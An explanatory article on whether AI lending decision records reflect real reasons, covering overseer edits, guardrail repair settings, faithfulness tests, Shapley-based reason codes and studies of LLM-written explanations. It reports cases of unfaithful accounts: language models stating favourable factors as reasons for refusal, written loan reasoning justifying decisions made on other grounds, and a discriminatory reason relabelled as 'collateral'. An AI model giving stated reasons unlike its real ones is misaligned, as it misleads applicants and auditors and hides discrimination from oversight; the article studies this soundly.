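# When an overseer edits an AI's output, does the record still reflect the real decision?

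## What is an AI decision record, and how can an overseer edit it?

An AI decision record is the information an organisation stores about a decision that an AI system made or helped to make. An applicant, an auditor or a court can later read it. For a refused loan, the record normally contains the decision and the reasons for it. An overseer can change both after the AI produces them and before they are filed.

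In an invented mortgage application, a buyer who earns $72,000 a year wants to borrow $270,000 towards a $300,000 house. The loan would be 90% of the house's value (the loan-to-value ratio), and the buyer's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would take 40% of monthly income (the debt-to-income ratio). The lender gives a language model these figures, along with the neighbourhood's income relative to the wider city and its share of minority residents. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used much the same set-up to audit four small open-source models for racial disparities. The models were given real US applications and asked to return one line with the decision and another with the reasons, chosen from a fixed list.

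Suppose the model answers that the lender should refuse the loan because the neighbourhood has a low income. That answer is the AI's output. It consists of a decision, its stated reasons and, with some models, a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its answer (also called its chain of thought). The output must then pass a check, which in this example compares the stated reason with a list of permitted reasons. "Low neighbourhood income" is not on the list, so an overseer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second model, steps in. Any change the overseer makes to get the output through the check is called a repair. In this case it replaces the neighbourhood reason with "collateral", the standard label for a problem with the property that secures the loan. The output now passes, the lender refuses the loan, and the reason recorded in the file is collateral.

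### Reason codes and the notice to the applicant

"Collateral" is a reason code, a standard label for a ground of refusal. US mortgage lenders report such codes to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the list. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* has nine grounds of denial:

1. Debt-to-income ratio (debt payments too large for the applicant's income)
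2. Employment history (a very short time in the job, for example)
3. Credit history (how the applicant has handled earlier debts)
4. Collateral (the property that would secure the loan)
5. Too little cash for the down payment or closing costs
6. Unverifiable information (the lender could not confirm what the applicant stated)
7. An incomplete application
8. Mortgage insurance denied (an insurer declined to cover the loan)
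9. Other

A lender may enter up to four codes for each application, and if it enters "Other" it must explain in a text field of at most 255 characters. The underlying rule, the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, requires only the principal reasons, so a lender with two should report two and leave the remaining spaces blank. The rule also requires the reasons to be specific and accurate.

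The codes are coarse, so "credit history" covers both one missed payment and a bankruptcy. The list in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues also included codes for credit history and employment, though the models received no information about either. The program that parsed their answers kept any code from 1 to 9 and dropped anything else, so it would have accepted an answer citing credit history. It could parse all 267,936 answers, which is good evidence that the models followed the format but no evidence about their reasons. A list of permitted codes cannot measure faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason describes what produced the decision. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, the degree to which the reason convinces a reader.

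After refusing credit or worsening its terms, a US lender sends the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, which by law must be the actual ones. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate report on the requirement's two purposes. The first was deterrence, since lenders who know they must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate. The second was to educate applicants, who would know what to work on if they learned that the problem was a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

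A specific reason also helps applicants catch mistakes, although the quoted passage does not mention this. For example, someone refused a loan for insufficient cash can send a bank statement the lender overlooked.

All three purposes depend on the stated reason being the real one. The buyer in the example might read "collateral" and pay for a second appraisal or save for a larger down payment. Neither would change a refusal based on the neighbours' incomes. A reader looking for discrimination would also have no cue to ask about the neighbourhood.

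The reason for a denial also ends up in other records. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that a lender must generally keep the application file for 25 months after telling a consumer of its decision, and most mortgage lenders must also enter the denial in the register that they file with the government. If the lender gave its reasons on the standard notice form or a similar one, the CFPB requires it to repeat those reasons in the register. If an overseer edits the reasons before the notice goes out, the edited version therefore goes into the register too. An auditor who finds that the notice and the register agree can conclude little more than that the reasons were copied correctly.

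### Five kinds of edit

Replacing the reason is only one of the things an overseer can do. The table applies five kinds of edit to the same application.

| Edit | In the example | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Poor area" becomes "neighbourhood income below the city median" | Same | Same ground, new words |
| Reason replacement | "Low neighbourhood income" becomes "collateral" | Same | Different ground |
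| Override | "Deny" becomes "approve" | Changes | The old reason no longer applies |
| Regeneration | The model receives the application again and writes a new answer | May change | May change |
| Deletion | The overseer removes the neighbourhood reason and adds nothing | Same | One ground disappears |

Rewording and reason replacement are the hardest edits to tell apart. If the model wrote "too many late card payments" and the overseer entered "credit history", most people would call that rewording, because the reason for refusal would be the same with some detail lost. A lender might defend "collateral" in the same way, since houses in poorer areas can be harder to resell. But collateral concerns the value of this house as security for this loan. The model had the loan-to-value ratio and could have given that reason but did not, so the edit is a replacement.

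An override raises a different problem because it can leave a decision without reasons. When an underwriter approves a loan the AI refused, nobody owes the applicant a list of reasons. But when the underwriter denies a loan the AI approved, the underwriter has to supply all the reasons, since the AI gave none for denying it.

Regeneration, where the overseer asks the model to answer again, is the least predictable edit. The model writes all of the final output, but it may change its decision as well as its reason. If the overseer tells it what was wrong with the first answer, it is also answering a different question.

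Deletion is sometimes the most modest edit, but it can still mislead the reader. If the model had given two reasons, debt-to-income ratio and neighbourhood income, an overseer could delete the second. Every remaining word in the notice would be the model's own, but the reader would think the debt ratio was the only reason. An overseer can also delete part of a reasoning trace, which shortens the supporting text but leaves the decision and the codes unchanged.

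People at work mix these kinds of edits. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe a customer-service case in which an AI agent drafts a reply and proposes a refund credit. A reviewer then changes the wording and the amount, and notes that the change is a goodwill adjustment. This combines a rewording with an override, although the paper uses "override" more broadly, for any human edit to an agent's draft. They warn that organisations may save such edits only as final text. A later reader would then see the letter and the final amount, with no sign that the agent had proposed a different one.

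### How software makes the repair

Much of this editing needs no human reviewer. Guardrails AI is a software library that sits between a language model and the program that uses its answers. It runs checks called validators, and the developer chooses in advance what happens when an answer fails one. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the choices with a validator that checks the output "damn you!" for rude words.

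Under the "fix" setting, the library cuts the offending word and returns "you!" Under "reask", it sends the model a new request that includes the error message, which amounts to regeneration. "Filter" removes the field that failed and keeps the rest of a structured answer, while "refrain" withholds the whole output. "Exception" stops with an error that the developer's program must handle. "Noop", short for no operation, lets the text through unchanged and logs the failure. A combined setting tries a fix first and asks the model again only if the fixed text still fails.

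These settings differ in what they do to the text and how they mark it. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator finds a name and an email address in a sentence. The noop setting returns the sentence unchanged and marks it as failed, while fix replaces the personal details with placeholders and marks the sentence as passed. Because the mark describes the text after the repair, a lender that stored only the final text and the word "passed" could not tell which outputs had been altered.

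A check on reason codes would resemble another example, in Guardrails AI's *Logs and History*. A model playing a fantasy game must choose a weapon from a list of four but answers "spoon". The validator rejects the answer and logs it with the permitted choices, but the field for a corrected value is empty. This is reasonable, because the list doesn't show which permitted item should replace a forbidden one.

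A validator of this kind does not change a lender's reason from "low neighbourhood income" to "collateral" unless somebody writes that substitution. The library allows this through a custom function, whose return value becomes the validated output. In Guardrails AI's demonstration, the function replaces an entire sentence with "CUSTOM LOGIC COMPLETE!" By default, the library only logs a failed check, so if such a system replaces reasons, a developer chose that behaviour and can be asked about it.

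The Guardrails AI library keeps the earlier versions of an output. Its *History and Logs* documentation distinguishes the raw output, exactly as the model wrote it, from the guarded output, which may contain corrected values. The log of one call has three raw answers in a row. The first lacks a required number, the second leaves it empty, and the third gives it as 1. The final answer printed for that call gives the number as 3, which appears in none of the raw answers. The documentation may mix two runs, but only a reader with both the raw and final answers would notice the mismatch.

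Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions over fixes and reasks for complex applications, because exceptions let developers handle different failures in different ways. A lending application, for example, could send some failures to a human underwriter.

### The AI's decision and the institution's decision

Once an underwriter is involved, there is both an AI decision (what the system proposed) and an institutional decision (what the lender did) to describe. The two are often the same, but US mortgage lending has kept them formally separate since long before language models.

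Most US mortgage applications go through an automated underwriting system, statistical software that estimates a loan's risk and checks whether the loan qualifies for a particular programme. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, explain that the system's recommendation does not bind the lender. An underwriter may refuse a loan that the system passed because they could not verify the applicant's income or the appraisal came in low. An underwriter may also approve a loan that the system did not pass, for instance because the applicant had a good explanation for a blemish in their credit history. In nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, lenders refused applicants in every racial and ethnic group more often than the systems did.

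Bhutta and colleagues write the two decisions as separate functions:

System's decision = g(X, u)

Lender's decision = h(X\*, u, w, r) + e

X stands for the risk factors in the government's mortgage data, such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and u stands for other factors the system considers, such as cash reserves. The lender uses X\*, the same figures after verification, which may have changed them. It may also add its own factors (w) and may, illegally, consider race (r). The last term, e, is human error. Even when both decisions are "deny", they can rest on different facts and different rules, so a reason that is correct for g may not be correct for h.

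Suppose the model in the invented application refuses the loan because of the neighbourhood. An underwriter then opens the file, orders an appraisal and finds that the house is worth $250,000, less than the loan, so the underwriter refuses on that ground. "Denied, collateral" now accurately records the institution's decision but not the AI's.

Or say the model refuses the loan because of the 40% debt ratio. The underwriter finds that the buyer earns more than the application stated, which lowers the ratio to 34%, but still refuses because the buyer started a new job last month. If the lender files the model's original reason, nobody has edited the output, but the lender is using an accurate record of the AI's decision as the record of its own decision, which was made for a different reason.

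An overseer can also change the label without anyone appraising the house, as in the example at the start of this section. The stored line, "denied, collateral", is identical to the one that follows a real appraisal.

The government register separates the two decisions only in part. The CFPB provides one field for the lender's action and others for the result from an automated underwriting system, so an entry can show "Approve/Eligible" beside "Application denied". But if a lender runs an application through the same system twice, it generally reports only the result closest in time to its decision, according to the CFPB. The fields also cover only systems developed by an organisation that has packaged mortgages into securities, or by a federal insurer or guarantor of mortgages. A lender outside those groups that builds its own model does not have to report the model's result. If the buyer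 in the example had applied to such a lender, the register would contain the refusal and the word "collateral", but not the model's result.

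## When does a stated reason count as the real one?

"Collateral" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, since lenders often do refuse loans over the property, but it is faithful only if the property helped produce that particular refusal. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace this distinction to Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and argue that blurring it is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge relies on the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it. An overseer who replaces an odd reason with a familiar one creates the same risk in a lender's files.

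Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They also argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would lead them to trust the correct answers, but the highlights would give them no information about how the model reached those answers.

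DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured the gap on real text in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On reports of medical trials, they ranked words by a model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much it draws on each word. The ranking scored 0.506 for agreement with the human marks, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking and 1 for perfect agreement. But deleting the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence no more than deleting random ones.

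That model was poor at its task, so this may be an extreme case. On film reviews, which another model classified almost perfectly, the gap was smaller but remained. Attention weights agreed with people better than LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results (0.417 against 0.280). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for the words that attention ranked highest.

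### Three tests of a reason

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and measuring how the model's score changes. The score is any number that rises with the model's support for its decision. For a refusal, it could be the predicted risk of default or the probability that a language model gives to the word "deny". In the formulas below, x is the application and s(x) is its score.

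Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test for explanations that give every feature a number:

Infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

φ is the explanation's list of numbers, and I is a change to the application. Multiplying each change by its feature's number and adding up the results (φ · I) gives the change in score that the explanation predicts. The rest of the formula subtracts the change that really happens. Lower is better, and zero means that the explanation predicted every tested change exactly.

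Suppose an explanation gives the debt-to-income ratio a weight of 0.1 per percentage point. Cutting the ratio from 40% to 30% should then lower the score by 1. If the score falls by only 0.2, the error is 0.8, and its square, 0.64, goes into the average.

DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for explanations that only name some features, as reason codes do. R stands for the named features:

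Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when the tester gives the model only the named features. A low value is good because it means those features are nearly enough to produce the decision. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the tester removes the named features. A high value is good because it means the decision depended on them. A tester can delete words from a text, but in a loan application usually has to substitute another value, such as an approved applicant's debt ratio.

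DeYoung and colleagues describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question. To use the infidelity formula, someone has to choose which changes to try. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explanation methods each have the lowest possible infidelity under some choice of changes. A lender using one of these methods could therefore choose changes that guarantee its method the best possible score.

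### Why the tests disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They build a model with four features, here called A, B, C and D, whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. They then evaluate three explanations, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

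| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The one that favours A and B has zero infidelity because the infidelity test in this example changes one feature at a time, and the explanation's values of 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the resulting changes in the score. But when the model sees only A and B, the score is just 1. Feature A matters a great deal, but mostly in combination with the other features.

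If each feature added a separate amount to the score, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank explanations in the same order, because keeping only the named features would preserve exactly the amount that removing them would take away. When features interact, those amounts can differ, and so can the rankings. Infidelity could give a different order even without interactions, because it depends on the explanation's numbers as well as its choice of features.

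Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the explanations. "Refused because of the debt-to-income ratio" could mean that the ratio was enough to cause the refusal, which sufficiency tests, or that the refusal depended on the ratio, which comprehensiveness tests. They rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in the meaning they assign to an explanation, the comparisons they make and how they combine the results. In their view, anyone who uses a measure has to justify those choices for the purpose at hand, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine them.

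This seems right for reason codes, which are too short to specify their own meaning. But some disagreements may arise simply because removing or replacing a feature can produce an application unlike any the model was trained on, and the model's score for it may not mean much.

### How a lender can pick the reasons

A lender with a complex model needs a procedure for turning a score into two or three reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed one at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure uses baseline Shapley values, which adapt a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It has five steps:

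1. The lender chooses an approved application as a reference. It can be a real one or an invented profile.
2. It calculates the gap between the refused applicant's score and the reference's. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default.
3. Starting from the reference, it switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value and notes how far the score moves at each switch.
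4. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the movements for each factor.
5. It reports the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

With two factors there are only two orders, and the calculation fits on one line. D marks the refused (declined) applicant's value and A the approved reference's value:

Contribution of factor 1 = ½ [f(D1, D2) − f(A1, D2)] + ½ [f(D1, A2) − f(A1, A2)]

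This is the average of factor 1's effect when factor 2 has already switched and its effect when factor 2 has not. The factors' contributions always add up to the full gap.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated credit card data, with a rule that refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. A short credit history accounted for 1.93 of the gap, and recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests for the applicant's file) accounted for 1.01. Together these made up about nine-tenths of the gap, so they would be the reasons listed on the notice.

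The lender also has to decide what counts as one factor. Another refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 85.8% and several overdue accounts. The model had three overlapping variables for overdue accounts. If the lender treats them separately, the two largest contributions are the number of overdue accounts and the amount overdue, so a notice with two reasons would list the same problem twice. When Nair and colleagues merged the three variables into one factor, credit history became the second-largest contribution.

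### Why the choice of approved applicant matters

Nair and colleagues list several possible references for comparison with a refused applicant: a profile with strong values on every variable, a profile with the median value of each variable, the closest profile the model would have approved, and the closest approved profile the applicant can reach by changing only what is easiest to change. They write that any reference will work with their method. That is true of the arithmetic, but the reference they used had a default risk of 1.6%, when the lender would have accepted 25%. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile can identify shortcomings that would not have led to a refusal.

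Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. They find some support in the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that interpretation, lenders may use a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, among other methods, but they may also use a comparison with all applicants.

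Even among applicants who only just passed, the choice of comparison group has a large effect. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files and compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the refused applicant. (Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

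One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit limit. The randomly chosen passers also used 53% on average, but only about half had any late payments. When the applicant was compared with this group, late payment was the leading reason, contributing 1.87, while credit use contributed −0.07. The similar passers had all paid late at some point, but used only 27% of their limits on average. When the applicant was compared with them, credit use was the leading reason, contributing 1.14, and late payment's contribution fell to 0.61.

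Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Still, the application and the model were the same in both versions, and both sets of contributions added up to the full gap. They point out that contributions can add up correctly even if the lender chose an inappropriate reference.

### When two factors work together

Baseline Shapley values can also leave out the factor an applicant would gain most from correcting. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 by itself, and inquiries add 2.5. The refused applicant has all four problems.

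When the lender switches the factors one at a time, whichever of credit history and utilisation comes later accounts for the whole 4. Each comes later in half the possible orders, so each averages 2. The contributions are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for credit history and utilisation. A notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

But correcting either the utilisation figure or the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, since the penalty applies only when both problems are present. Fixing delinquency would lower it by 3, and fixing inquiries by 2.5. If the utilisation figure was a reporting mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though no other single correction would lower the score more.

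The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests also apply to the example. If the approved reference has none of the four problems, the refused applicant's score is 9.5 higher than the reference's.

| Reasons on the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |
| Utilisation and credit history | 5.5 | 4 |

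The notice chosen with baseline Shapley values has the best sufficiency of any pair. Naming utilisation and delinquency ties with naming credit history and delinquency for the best comprehensiveness. The choice depends on what the notice is for, and an applicant who wants to know what to fix would be better served by the pair that includes utilisation.

Ranking factors by how much the score would fall if the applicant corrected each one alone can also fail, as in a case Shanklin and colleagues describe. A penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets zero and the notice might mention neither. Baseline Shapley values would give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, but they say a lender that divides up joint effects should explain why that division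 should determine which reasons the applicant sees.

### Does disagreement mean that any reason will do?

In the example above, the tests disagree about how to choose among four factors, all of which affect the score. A lender can't conclude from this that any reason on the permitted list is as good as any other.

If collateral is added as a fifth factor that the model ignores, its Shapley value is zero whichever approved applicant is the reference, because switching it never changes the score. Its comprehensiveness is also zero, because removing it changes nothing. Keeping collateral and replacing everything else lowers the score to the reference's level, which is the worst sufficiency possible here. An explanation that gives collateral a positive number has higher infidelity than one that gives it zero, at least when the test changes one feature at a time. A lender could defend several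 different lists for this applicant, but none that includes collateral.

The same check would work on the invented mortgage application, in which an overseer replaced "low neighbourhood income" with "collateral". An auditor could lower the loan-to-value ratio from 90% to 70%, ask the model again and see whether the probability of "deny" changes. The auditor should also repeat this with the other figures changed, because a factor can matter in combination even when changing it alone has no effect. If the probability never changes, collateral was not the model's reason in any of these tests.

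Passing this check is only a minimum. In the Wells Fargo example, the first applicant's card and loan balances accounted for 3.9% of the gap, so they were connected to the refusal, but few people would call them a principal reason. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore differ from it on some inputs. Every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, so such a standard wouldn't help a lender choose between a good list and a poor one.

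### When the explainer and the reader want different things

The remaining freedom matters most when the person giving the explanation would rather avoid a challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, and the bank chooses the explanation method.

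Bordt and colleagues show how much choice the bank has over which explanation to give. They ran four explanation methods on one person's result from one model and got markedly different accounts of which features mattered. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 valid explanations per person of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". In a toy example with two population groups, they changed only the reference data for SHAP, a popular method that also uses Shapley values. This shifted almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

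They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that basic checks can rule out unreasonable methods but cannot show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. In the collateral example, the tests excluded an irrelevant factor but could not decide between the several lists that remained. An adversarial bank can choose whichever of those lists is hardest to contest. The experiments show that banks have this opportunity, but not how often they use it.

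They advise an outside examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by looking for discrimination. This is good advice for a regulator, but an applicant usually cannot query the model and has only the notice to go on.

Later work has found more ways to exploit this freedom. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into bands can change the explanation for a rejection without changing the decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that providers can pick a convenient explanation and still claim to be technically correct.

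Others have tried to limit this freedom. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues with a cryptographic method. A bank commits to one model and one explanation procedure, then proves for each explanation that it used both, without revealing the model. This would stop the bank from switching procedures for a troublesome applicant, although it could still choose a favourable procedure at the start. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation, stating, for example, how stable the explanation is, and develops a version for loan decisions. An applicant could learn from the card that the leading reason depends heavily on the explanation method.

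All of these proposals concern explanations of a model. Shanklin and colleagues set human intervention aside and consider only refusals made by the model and its threshold. If an underwriter refuses a loan because of a low appraisal that the model never saw, changing the model's inputs cannot show whether the appraisal was the real reason.

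## How well do stated credit reasons match the decision before anyone edits them?

An overseer can hide the real reason for a refusal only if the AI's output included it. If a model refused a loan because of the neighbourhood but gave "credit history" as its reason, changing that to "collateral" would replace one false reason with another. How often unedited reasons are true depends on how the lender produces them. A lender can use a scoring model and a separate tool that identifies the factors behind each score, sometimes with a language model to put those factors into sentences. Or a language model can make the decision and give its own reasons, as in the invented mortgage application.

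### Tools that pick out the factors

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology, worked with two Stanford professors to compare several of these tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) covers products from seven companies and some open-source tools. The researchers knew of no other independent public test of this kind in consumer lending. The tools had to explain credit models trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, and the most complex models used hundreds of features. For the test of refusal reasons, the companies received data on 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10%, the cut-off for approval.

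Blattner and Spiess had no list of true reasons to compare the tools' answers with, so they tested the answers indirectly. They found other applicants with similar values on the factors a tool had named and checked whether the model would refuse them too. They also improved the named factors and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell, then compared that with the fall from improving random factors or closely correlated ones.

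Some tools did well on both tests, while others did no better than a random choice of factors. The good tools all used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and reported the factors that added most to the applicant's risk. The weaker ones used LIME or ranked SHAP values by size, ignoring their sign. They worked adequately on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a serious flaw in a tool for explaining refusals, because a large negative value means the factor helped the applicant, so a long and spotless credit history could be listed as a reason for refusal.

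Even the good tools sometimes named different factors for the same applicant. Most of this disagreement disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped related features, as in the Wells Fargo example of overdue accounts. Since a reason code also covers a group of related features, the disagreement may not matter much for a notice.

The researchers could not test how the lender turns factors into reason codes, because the data provider had masked some feature names. This step depends on the lender's judgement, so the notice can give the wrong code even when a tool finds the right factor. Because the tests were relative, they show that some tools beat a random choice but can't confirm that the named factors were the most important ones.

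### Turning the factors into sentences

Few applicants could interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, so researchers have asked language models to write the explanation. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, began with the easiest version of the task. They trained two scoring models on loans from the online lender LendingClub, ranked the 24 features by importance for each of 500 loans, and told three language models to copy the ranking. The only mistake in 3,000 outputs was in a feature's name, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months". But the models did not have to write sentences or say whether a factor had helped or hurt the borrower.

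Geng and colleagues then withheld the ranking. The language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, and had to name the four most important features. On average they got 6–23% of the four right, depending on the language model and the scoring model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right. Two worked examples raised the range to 18–52%.

All three language models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, but a newer model would have the same problem, because one borrower's application does not show how much weight a scoring model gives to each feature. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied instead on general beliefs about credit, which would produce reasons that sound right for almost any lender.

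Giving the language model the factors is therefore safer, but the explanation it writes may still depart from them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe one such failure. They built a scoring system from 32,581 loan applications and combined SHAP and LIME to find the main factors. They then gave phi-2, a small language model, the top four factors, the direction of each, and the applicant's profile. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old renter earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the system put the chance of default at 94%.

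| Factor | Effect on the predicted risk | Effect according to phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture purpose | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it | Raised it |

The loan amount had almost three times the effect of any other factor, but the explanation didn't mention it. Pratama and Tseng think phi-2's assumptions about credit overrode the information it received. This is convincing for the venture purpose, since business ventures sound risky. It doesn't explain the mistake about income, because assuming that a high income is good would have led to the right answer. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot give a failure rate, and phi-2 is very small by current standards.

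In their other measurements, income raised the predicted risk for about half of 100 applicants and lowered it for the rest, so nobody could work out the direction of its effect from the word "income" alone. Some of this variation may be genuine, since the same income can be ample for a small loan and too little for a large one.

A reason can also accurately describe the scoring model and still omit something important. In this system, an earlier default ranked 16th of 17 features because the loan grade, an internal rating, already reflected it. An explanation might cite the grade without mentioning the default that lowered it.

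Pratama and Tseng propose automatically checking that the finished text names only factors that were supplied, gives the right direction for each, and includes the strongest one. Phi-2's explanation would have failed all three checks. They recommend using a fixed template whenever an explanation fails.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an idea of how common such errors are. The researchers had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions from four datasets, covering German loan applicants, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. The prompt gave the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, including the sign of each. A sixth language model then extracted the claims from each explanation to compare with the SHAP values. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions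 by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Direction correct, all datasets | Direction correct, German loans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

All five models repeated the applicant's figures more accurately, getting at least 90% correct on every dataset. An explanation can therefore include the right figures but be wrong about whether they helped or hurt the application.

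In 86% of the direction errors, the explanation presented a favourable factor as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood". In the German data, the scoring model counted three bad-sounding factors in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these factors correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did in 80% to 94% of cases. An applicant who read that the missing account had counted against them might open one, and the model might then rate them as a higher risk.

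The experiment made this error easy to make. The researchers chose the three features with the largest effects, whether helpful or harmful, as some of the weaker FinRegLab tools did. The language models therefore often had to explain a bad outcome with good factors. For a third of the students, all three factors were favourable. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes invented a weakness to fit the outcome, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. A lender that supplied only the harmful factors would probably see fewer of these errors.

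The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini named the checking account as the main factor in German loan refusals whether or not it was. The account was the main factor less often for women, so the explanations were right about the main factor in 65% of women's cases and 90% of men's. Removing sex from the prompt would not fix an error like this, because the error comes from the other details in the application.

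### When the language model makes the decision

If a language model decides the application itself, researchers have no separate scoring model whose factors they can compare with the stated reasons. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's written loan reasoning can justify a decision made on other grounds, so the model's own account is not enough. Researchers can, however, change part of the application and see whether the decision or the reasons change.

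Agarwal and colleagues did this with 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods in five states with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They showed the models each application twice, first as recorded and then with the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income changed. The new values came from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, chosen to have nearly the same relative income. The applicant's own income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same, and neither version gave the applicant's race.

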